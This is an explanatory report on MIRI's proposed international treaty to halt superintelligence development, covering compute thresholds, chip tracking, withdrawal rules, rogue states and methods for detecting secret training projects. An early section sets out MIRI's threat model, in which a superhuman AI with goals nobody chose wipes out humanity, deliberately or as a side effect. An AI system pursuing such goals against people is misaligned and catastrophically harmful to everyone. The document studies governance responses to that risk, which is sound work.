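# How MIRI's proposals for an international AI halt deal with rogue states and secret projects

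## What MIRI proposes and why it must cover every country

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies risks from advanced AI. It wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares is its president. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky regards safety testing, risk-based regulation and talk of "safe labs" as distractions from a binding global shutdown. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research, but its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranked policy and communications above research. Its Technical Governance Team now writes the detailed proposals.

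### The premise and what follows from it

MIRI believes that ASI built with methods like today's would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. An automated training process adjusts an AI's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the system performs well. Developers don't write its goals by hand, and nobody can yet read the weights well enough to tell what those goals are, or edit them to give it chosen ones. MIRI expects a system far more capable than people, with goals nobody chose, to wipe out humanity either deliberately, perhaps because people might build a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

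A New York Times reporter recalls in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that Yudkowsky once told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. A reader can think that estimate far too high and still accept the case for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, notes that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and argues that governments tolerate nothing close to such odds in the nuclear industry or elsewhere.

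Scher and colleagues think nobody, anywhere, knows how to align ASI, that is, how to make it reliably pursue what people want. They therefore think it would be unsafe whoever built it, and they reject helping a careful American laboratory build it before a careless one elsewhere does. That policy might be sensible if only the careful laboratory could build ASI safely.

On that view, a halt that doesn't cover every country is not worth much. Arms treaties usually do some good even without full membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left it and built them too. Scher and colleagues think a similar record for ASI would be a disaster, because they compare one ASI built by one country outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

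They also estimated, in 2025, how much delay partial halts would produce. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing beyond their borders, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These rough figures, for which the team cites the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measure how long a laggard would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped, not how long it would need to reach ASI. Scher and colleagues say they do not know how far ASI lies beyond that point. But if the laggard then moves at the leaders' old pace, the halt delays ASI by the same amount whether ASI is two years off or twenty. Six months is very little compared with the thirty years or more that Yudkowsky thinks it could take to make superhuman AI safe.

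A halt can cover every country without every country signing it. In notes added days after his first public call for a halt, Yudkowsky wrote that a plan that needed every country's voluntary consent would not be viable, and that a coalition of willing powers would have to hold the rest to the halt. Scher and colleagues expect less resistance. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to permitted AI, backed by sanctions, though a government that doubts the danger or wants the advantages of ASI would still have reason to hold out. Parties would promise to prevent ASI work on their own territory and to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that they would not have to enforce the ban on countries that have not joined.

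### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky first called for a halt before a general audience in TIME on March 29, 2023. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which he had refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the closure of the big clusters of GPUs (the chips on which companies train AI), and tracking of every GPU sold. He also wanted a ceiling on training computation, to be lowered over the years as algorithms improved. No government or military would be exempt. He could imagine one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology, but offered to drop it if it complicated anything. He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and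 spent the next two days clarifying that statement. The article did not give a figure for the ceiling or propose a body to count the chips.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length version of the argument with a large online supplement. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page in the supplement to chapter 13, defends a ban on individuals owning more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs". The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, and nine of them, one more than the limit, cost at least $270,000 at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares take no joy in the limit, but they reason that setting it too low would hamper a few people's projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone.

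The supplement also included a draft treaty. The page *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes it as a starting point, written by people who are not policy experts and intended for a world whose leaders already recognize the danger.

The Technical Governance Team published the full draft agreement in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, most of them with notes on the team's reasoning and on precedents from older treaties. In July 2026 the paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference. The draft agreement supplies the mechanisms missing from Yudkowsky's 2023 article, but it is much milder in one respect. Yudkowsky wanted the big clusters shut down, while the draft would let existing chips go on running existing models under supervision. Regulators could also allow self-driving cars, medical technology and other narrow uses.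 Scher and colleagues describe this as a compromise between safety and political viability. They acknowledge that a country that decided to break out, meaning to build ASI before anyone could stop it, would already have the hardware. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, breaking out might take the same country a decade or more.

### What the draft agreement would limit

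A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts an AI's weights. The draft agreement measures its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that the chips perform. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so they limit computation as a proxy. Regulators can also find the hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

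Because chips differ in speed, computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, housed together or networked, is a covered chip cluster, which a party would have to declare and keep in a monitored facility. The right-hand column below shows how long 16 H100s running at full speed would take to reach each training limit.

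| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (Monitored Threshold) | Larger runs need approval and supervision | About a week |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on larger runs that further train an existing model | About ten weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | Ban on all larger runs | About two years |

Real training gets perhaps half of a chip's theoretical speed, so a cheat would need longer than these times suggest. They still show why the team set the limit at 16 chips, since a forbidden run from scratch would take the largest unmonitored cluster years. The limit on further training, which the draft calls post-training, looks weaker. A group with 16 chips could take an older model past 10^23 FLOP in three to five months without owning anything it had to declare. By the team's count, 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and developers have released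 the weights of many of them for anyone to download. Counting chips would not catch a group that small, so enforcing the rule would depend on law and intelligence work.

The draft agreement allows 16 chips in one place or on one network, while the book's supplement allows one person to own eight. Scher and colleagues wanted a figure high enough that ordinary people would almost never cross it (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and low enough that nobody could easily spread a big run over many small sites. They call their numbers guesses. With a limit of eight chips, all the times in the table double, which helps but does not change the overall result much.

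The Strict Threshold is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when the team was writing, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and in 2023 GPT-4 took more than ten times the amount the proposal would permit. The team wanted a margin because algorithms improve. It uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run at the Monitored Threshold would achieve what takes a run at the Strict Threshold today, and eventually home computers would become dangerous. This is why the proposal includes its most contentious part, a ban on research that advances general AI or would undermine verification.

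For a training run between the two thresholds, a developer would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP involved, and use only techniques on an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before the run could start. For legal purposes, ASI means an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Parties would presume that any unauthorised work beyond the limits is aimed at ASI, so nobody would need to prove what a violator was trying to build.

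Two bodies would run all this. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and the budget and decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate monitoring, keep the list of approved techniques and propose changes to the technical limits. Its Director-General could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues defend the Council's small size by arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster. But because the Council decides by consensus, either country could block a measure aimed at itself.

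Scher and colleagues single out countries outside the agreement and covert, state-backed ASI projects inside member countries as threats that might defeat it. They do not promise that the safeguards would stop either. They expect leaders to have to weigh the risk that a hidden project builds ASI despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

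The plan depends on the United States and China, which have discussed AI in 2026, but only much smaller measures. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about guardrails in May and signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The two governments held a first AI dialogue before Xi came to Washington in September, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted that dialogue with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. At the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

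The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House announced would meet by November, as reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, explains that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not specifically about ASI in MIRI's sense.

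On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington expected two things from it: an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also said the US and China would go on competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

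Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

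MIRI has sketched a path by which the two countries could reach a treaty in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking the chips within its borders. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, make regular disclosures about powerful systems and give advance notice of major training runs. In the last stage, they would negotiate limits that each could verify. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods resemble parts of the middle stage, but nothing announced so far involves counting chips, giving notice of a training run or capping one.

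Besides slowness, another obstacle is the loss of America's technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their agreement. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep that lead.

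## Countries that refuse to join, withdraw or race openly

### Why a leader might build ASI anyway

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a leader who understood how far everyone is from controlling ASI would be afraid of dying, and so would want to join and help enforce a treaty against building it. They note that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them on its enemies. In their view, people who expect some country to defect are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. They concede that a reckless state might take that bet, but they think the real odds are far worse.

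The comparison with North Korea is imperfect. North Korea gained a deterrent by building nuclear bombs, without having to use one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no country could benefit from ASI in this way, because building it would itself be fatal. But this would dissuade only leaders who believed it.

The prize needed to make building ASI worthwhile depends heavily on the odds of extinction. As an illustration, suppose death has a value of 0 and the status quo a value of 1. Let p be the chance that building ASI causes extinction, and V the value of the prize if it doesn't. Building ASI beats the status quo on average only if (1 − p) × V is greater than 1, which means that V must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). At p = 5 percent, V must exceed about 1.05, slightly more than the value of the status quo. At p = 95 percent, it must exceed 20.

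So a leader who shares MIRI's view of the danger has little reason to build. But leaders will disagree about p, the chance of extinction, and the argument weakens quickly as p falls. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 percent chance should be enough for governments to agree to a halt. At 10 percent, however, a prize worth 1.11 is enough to justify building to a leader who considers only the average outcome, even if that risk is intolerable for humanity as a whole.

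The calculation also assumes that a country which holds back gets to keep the status quo. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a case where it doesn't. The United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back, and it considers a Chinese victory just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, because building gives it a 90 percent chance of avoiding the worst outcome, compared with 80 percent if it holds back. The right-hand column below adds that 20 percent risk to the calculation.

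| Chance that building causes extinction | Prize needed if no rival would build | Prize needed if a rival has a 20% chance of building |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 16 |

A figure below 1 means that building ASI is the better choice even if the prize for winning is worse than the status quo. This assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as death. A leader who would rather live under a rival's ASI than die has much less reason to race.

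Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does, so they don't conclude that a race is inevitable. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold would be much higher if the payoff for racing alone were 9, so the example mostly shows why they emphasize verification so much.

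MIRI has a separate reply for a leader who doesn't believe in the danger. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all said clearly that they would treat any attempt to build ASI as a threat to their lives, Yudkowsky and Soares think even a doubter probably wouldn't want to risk it. In the calculation, the coalition lowers the odds of finishing. Suppose it stops four attempts in five, and a country it stops ends up half as well off as before. A leader who puts p at 5 percent would then need a prize worth about 3.2, rather than 1.05. That would deter a cautious doubter, but it might not deter one who expects ASI to make the country ten times richer or who thinks the coalition is bluffing.

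### Keeping chips out of reach

A country outside the agreement can't get far without enough chips, whatever its leader believes. Under Article VI of the draft agreement, the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip production, covering the manufacture of processors and memory as well as testing, packaging and assembly. It would also track each new chip until it was installed in a declared cluster. Factories that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap the world's annual production to prevent anyone from stockpiling chips for a later breakout.

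Parties could normally trade AI chips with each other, but a party would need the consensus of the Executive Council to buy chip-making machines. The council would consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because a chip has a useful life of only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer. They especially worry about a country that joins, builds a chip industry and then withdraws.

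Non-parties would normally get neither chips nor machines, and would need the coalition's permission to buy other advanced chips. The draft counts any chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced, which, read literally, includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Such a rule would give the coalition considerable leverage over a holdout, but it would also punish that country's whole population for its government's refusal to sign.

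In a post about countries outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says it expects these controls to work because replacing the companies that AI chips depend on would be virtually impossible if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. A country outside the coalition would have to replace TSMC; ASML, whose extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the smallest features onto a chip; and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

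Export denial does little about a country that already has a large stock of chips when the agreement begins. The team expects a non-party's stock to shrink as chips break or become obsolete, but that takes years. The team calls it vital that countries with large stocks join, and it hopes that their dependence on trade with the United States or China will persuade them.

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, needs special treatment. China's position on the island makes ordinary membership difficult, but treating Taiwan as an ordinary non-member would cut the coalition off from its main chip supplier. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy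 Agency (IAEA).

A country without chips could still rent them, because the draft would let non-parties use data centres in member countries over the internet, with the same monitoring as everyone else. Scher and colleagues say the coalition could ban this too if necessary. The United States has already gone further against China. A Commerce Department rule issued on November 16, 2026 restricts remote access as well as exports, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports that the controls now reach some overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies.

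### China's own supply chain

The team's post describes China's progress in copying the chip supply chain as slow. China still trails in manufacturing. According to Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, a Huawei phone processor launched in late 2025 was the most advanced chip made in China at the time, and the research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Chinese firms hope to narrow the gap with deep-ultraviolet lithography, an older technique than the one ASML monopolises.

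But China does not need the best chips to train large models. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips, as the Korean outlet iNews24 reported in 정 (2026), *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*. China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s would take about twelve days to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Even if each of Meituan's chips were only a tenth as fast as an H100, its cluster would reach the threshold in less than three days.

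Chip supply is growing as well. Huawei expects its next Ascend processor in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The memory maker CXMT took in about $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly seven times as much as a year earlier, which Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, attributes to both higher output and higher prices in a shortage. That growth is in ordinary memory, so it doesn't by itself show that China can replace high-bandwidth memory. But computing power remains scarce. The founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax called the shortage the biggest constraint on its latest model, 정 reports.

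A self-sufficient Chinese chip industry would in one way help an agreement that China helps to lead, because a third country would then face a coalition that controls both supply chains. But inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories as closely as TSMC's, since a factory that escaped them could supply a non-party or a secret project. The other members would also have less to threaten China with if it withdrew, because it could go on replacing its chips after they cut it off. If it still depended on foreign machines and memory, it would start to run short soon after the cutoff.

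### Rewards, sanctions and emigrating researchers

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would rather turn outsiders into members than police them indefinitely. Members could use the coalition's data centres for beneficial AI, and richer countries would give poorer ones technical help and share the costs. The team expects the United States and China to do most of the monitoring early on, when it is most expensive, so that small countries could join later without paying for that early work. These benefits should appeal to a country with few chips of its own, but much less to a government that wants a more powerful AI than the agreement allows.

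Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, restrictions on raw materials for AI hardware, and possibly wider sanctions and visa bans. Without the import bans, companies outside the agreement could skip the costs of safety and monitoring and undercut companies inside it, which would then have reason to lobby their own governments against joining. Companies in non-member countries would also lobby to stay out, since they could make huge profits by working close to ASI and would not pay for the damage if it killed everyone. The team fears that reluctance to join could spread from one country to the next.

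It lists other dangers. A member could secretly move research to a non-party. A non-party could develop a more capable model than members are allowed, or find ways to train dangerous AI with fewer chips, though the team thinks a country short of computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. If a non-party raced to build ASI, members that weren't sure they could stop it might abandon the agreement and race too.

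Emigration makes several of these problems worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A rogue state would not need to hire many of them. Under Article VIII, parties would promise not to assist banned research, including through funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The team says these duties apply to people wherever they go. It wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they cross the agreed red lines, even after moving to a non-party, and it would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from visiting rogue states.

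Article VIII requires each party to stop banned research within its own jurisdiction. To prosecute a citizen for research in a country outside the agreement, a member would need a domestic law that covers work done abroad, and it would still have to get hold of the person. Paying researchers to stay may work better. MIRI's team proposes funded posts in safer fields, which would also force a rogue state to offer researchers more. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, is a precedent.

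### Leaving the agreement

A party could withdraw under Article XV if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues took from older treaties. It would have to give twelve months' notice, the same as under the Outer Space Treaty and longer than the 90 days required under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft would also require the country, during the notice period, to send its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. The team found no real precedent for this condition. The country would leave with no set of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. It would then be treated like any other non-party, and the coalition could act against it if it worked toward ASI.

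Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea is the hard case. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions, even though North Korea no longer considered itself bound by the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a country that has left a treaty, but the sanctions failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

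The surrender clause would help if a country followed the rules for withdrawing. But a government that planned to build ASI would have a strong reason not to give notice, because it would then have to surrender the chips it needed. It could instead expel the inspectors and start training. The clause would at least make the breach obvious, so the other members would not have to argue about whether the country was within its rights.

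It would be harder still to apply to the United States or China. The draft doesn't suspend a departing member's vote on the Executive Council, so a superpower that was leaving could apparently veto every location proposed for its chips. Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or require new chips to have locks that stop them from working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them. The team left these stronger measures out of the draft, which it says sticks to minimal methods of deterrence.

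### Breakout, and whether to destroy the chips

Those devices matter because the draft would leave so much hardware running. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down chip production and destroying existing chips, but decided against it because people would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they think inspectors can track chips and check how they are used. They were not convinced that a longer warning justified the loss.

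If countries keep their chips, one that breaks out could train a large model quickly. By the team's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in under three hours and reach a hundred times that threshold in less than twelve days. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce ASI, and a government might need many runs and months of research. The coalition could also slow a breakout in advance by limiting the bandwidth between chips, since training needs far more of it than running a finished model. Still, the draft's dispute procedure gives an accused country five days to explain itself. Destroying the chips and factories would give the coalition years of warning.

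The same choice came up in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a scenario that it recommends governments follow. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI could keep improving under supervision, mostly through more computing power rather than better algorithms. To make that progress reversible, each side would be able to destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. One summary, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes kill switches held by the rival. It also describes putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. These measures resemble the devices that MIRI's team left out.

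In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A wouldn't simply dismantle the chip supply chain. The commenter suggested destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the lithography machines, and breaking up the teams that know how to build them. The commenter estimated that if the deal later failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate a new deal. The commenter guessed that the stock-market crash would be two to three times as large as under Plan A, and thought governments would be better at controlling machines than at judging which algorithms are dangerous.

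A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of a hidden project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would gain little advantage under Plan A, because the supervised projects would have far more computing power, but it could have no competitors in a world that had given up its chips. The commenter answered that spies would probably find it, that its chips would wear out in about five years without replacements, and that two governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories wouldn't attempt such a project. Someone else disputed the last point, arguing that each country could still gain an advantage from an AI somewhat more powerful than the agreed limit, and that greater fear would only lead them to set a lower limit, which they would be just as tempted to exceed.

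That objection applies to MIRI's draft as well. The supplement argues that nobody who understood ASI would build it, but a leader can be terrified of ASI and still want a model slightly above the Strict Threshold. The draft is also open to criticism from both sides of the debate. It keeps the chips that make a quick breakout possible, and it stops AI from advancing, so a cheat would have no large supervised project to outrun, whereas under Plan A it would. MIRI accepts the lack of supervised projects because it thinks they could kill everyone too. If so, the better remedy for a short warning would be fewer chips, or chips that a rival can switch off. Kill switches would need hardware that a determined government could not tamper with, which Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 estimate, think may take another two to five years to develop.

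## Finding secret projects inside member countries

A government could sign the agreement, leave some of its chips undeclared and train a forbidden model in secret. The draft's main defence against this is chip consolidation. Article V would require each party to find every covered chip cluster on its territory, put it in a facility that inspectors can monitor, and send the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips and their locations. The party would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

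Owners would keep their chips. Scher and colleagues expect most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stay where they are and have monitoring equipment added. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

### How fast a hidden cluster could train

Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and larger clusters would need proportionately less time. These estimates account for the fact that real training wastes half of a chip's capacity. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed and offsets this loss.

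| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When clusters above this size should be registered |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under the schedule on the right, from an appendix to the draft, inspectors would reach the smallest clusters in each group at about the time those clusters could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters could finish earlier. A cluster of 9,000 chips, for example, could reach the Strict Threshold in 1.3 days, so it could complete seven such runs before its deadline on day 10. Scher and colleagues would narrow this gap by having each government track its clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect.

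The schedule also conflicts with Article V, which gives each party 120 days to locate, consolidate and register every covered cluster. A country that followed the appendix would be in breach of the article for about twenty months. Perhaps the team meant to give owners 120 days to report their chips and the police two years to find the owners who hadn't, since the appendix has all the reports arriving by day 100, but the article doesn't make that distinction. Negotiators would need to resolve the conflict, because a government hiding chips could otherwise claim they were part of an ordinary backlog.

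### Searching for undeclared chips

Scher and colleagues rate each method of finding chips on how well it would help a government search its own country and how well it would help other countries check that government's work. The table summarises their ratings for clusters of 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Method | Government searching its own country | Other countries checking on it |
|---|---|---|
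| Sales records | Strong down to 1,000 chips, weaker below | Strong at every size |
| Satellites | Strong from 10,000 up, weaker at 1,000 | The same |
| Power use | Some help from 10,000 up | Strong from 10,000 up |
| Site inspections | Strong down to 100, weaker at 16 | The same |
| Interviews | Strong down to 100, weaker at 16 | Some help at every size |
| Black-market monitoring | Strong at 100 and below, weaker at 1,000 | Strong at 10,000 and below |
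| Sting operations | Strong at 100 and below | None |
| Whistleblowers | Some help at every size | Strong at every size |

The largest sites are easy to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size needs transmission lines and a substation that satellites can see. Inspectors could visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. But 1,000 chips draw only 0.7 megawatts, as much as many ordinary industrial buildings. At that size, investigators would have to rely mainly on documents and what people tell them.

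When the state is hiding the chips, several of these methods become much less useful. The police won't run stings against their own government's project, and technicians may lie to foreign interviewers. Satellites can still spot large sites, and sales records held abroad are still useful. The team's strong rating for sales records seems too generous for a country that makes its own chips. Nvidia could tell American investigators what it had sold to Chinese buyers, but Huawei's records are in China, where a government running a secret project could alter them. Inspectors at the factories would help track new chips, but not those Huawei had already delivered.

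Smuggling makes old chips even harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even if 99 percent of 100,000 smuggled chips were found, the remaining 1,000 could reach the Strict Threshold in twelve days. The researchers therefore propose monitoring repair shops, informal resellers and smuggling networks. They also suggest that governments buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to those who bring them in.

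The original definition of a covered cluster also left a gap. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that developers could spread forbidden training across separate sites, which was illegal under the draft but hard to detect. MIRI proposes counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, so that more clusters would have to register and cheating would be more expensive and easier to notice. MIRI has since concluded that cost alone would not deter a determined developer, and that regulators would also need chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

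### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors would also have to watch the chips a country had declared, because companies would be allowed to use them to run existing models but not to train large new ones. Article VII provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. If the Coalition Technical Body decided these methods couldn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

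Some of the tools are still research projects. In 2026 MIRI presented a classifier that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power draw, without reading the data on it. It also proposed a device that would record a fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later ask the owner to send the same data again and check that the fingerprints matched. A third paper showed that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly if they know how the operator's hardware and software were set up, so an operator who cheated could no longer blame small discrepancies on rounding. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system that rival states could quickly fit to existing data centres, but it is a working paper meant to find out where other researchers disagree.

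Military and intelligence data centres would be harder to check. The draft allows for less physical access to sensitive sites and more reliance on automated methods, because few governments would otherwise sign. A state could exploit this by hiding a secret project at one of these sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that foreign intelligence may not be able to see into military facilities, which is one reason they rely so heavily on whistleblowers.

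They believe the agreement as a whole would have been technically sufficient to prevent ASI if governments had adopted it in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) is more cautious. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance through six largely independent approaches, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. But some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested, and the paper lists research problems that need significant progress first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) also concludes that verification could work with enough investment, though Scher is one of its authors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that engineers have largely not examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on.

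Baker and colleagues also consider projects that are easier to find, because they use thousands of chips for months, whereas MIRI's draft would require finding clusters of a few dozen chips. Their qualified optimism therefore supports MIRI's case about large data centres but is little evidence about the small clusters, which, according to the appendix, would take two years to find.

### Watching researchers and protecting informants

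Article IX adds checks on people, since a secret project needs researchers as well as chips. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who have worked on restricted topics or who work in related fields, and would track where they work. Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

Interviewing the few thousand technical staff at the top AI companies looks manageable. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large project, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI unnoticed. A researcher's own government may also oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, and someone working on that government's secret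 project is unlikely to admit it with an official watching.

MIRI has since examined nearly thirty ways of verifying limits on research, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code. It regards whistleblower protection as the easiest to introduce because it requires no new technology. Under Article X, parties would have to protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, and their families, from retaliation. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports. Parties would also offer informants asylum, travel documents and safe transit. The United States did something similar in 1992, when it set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

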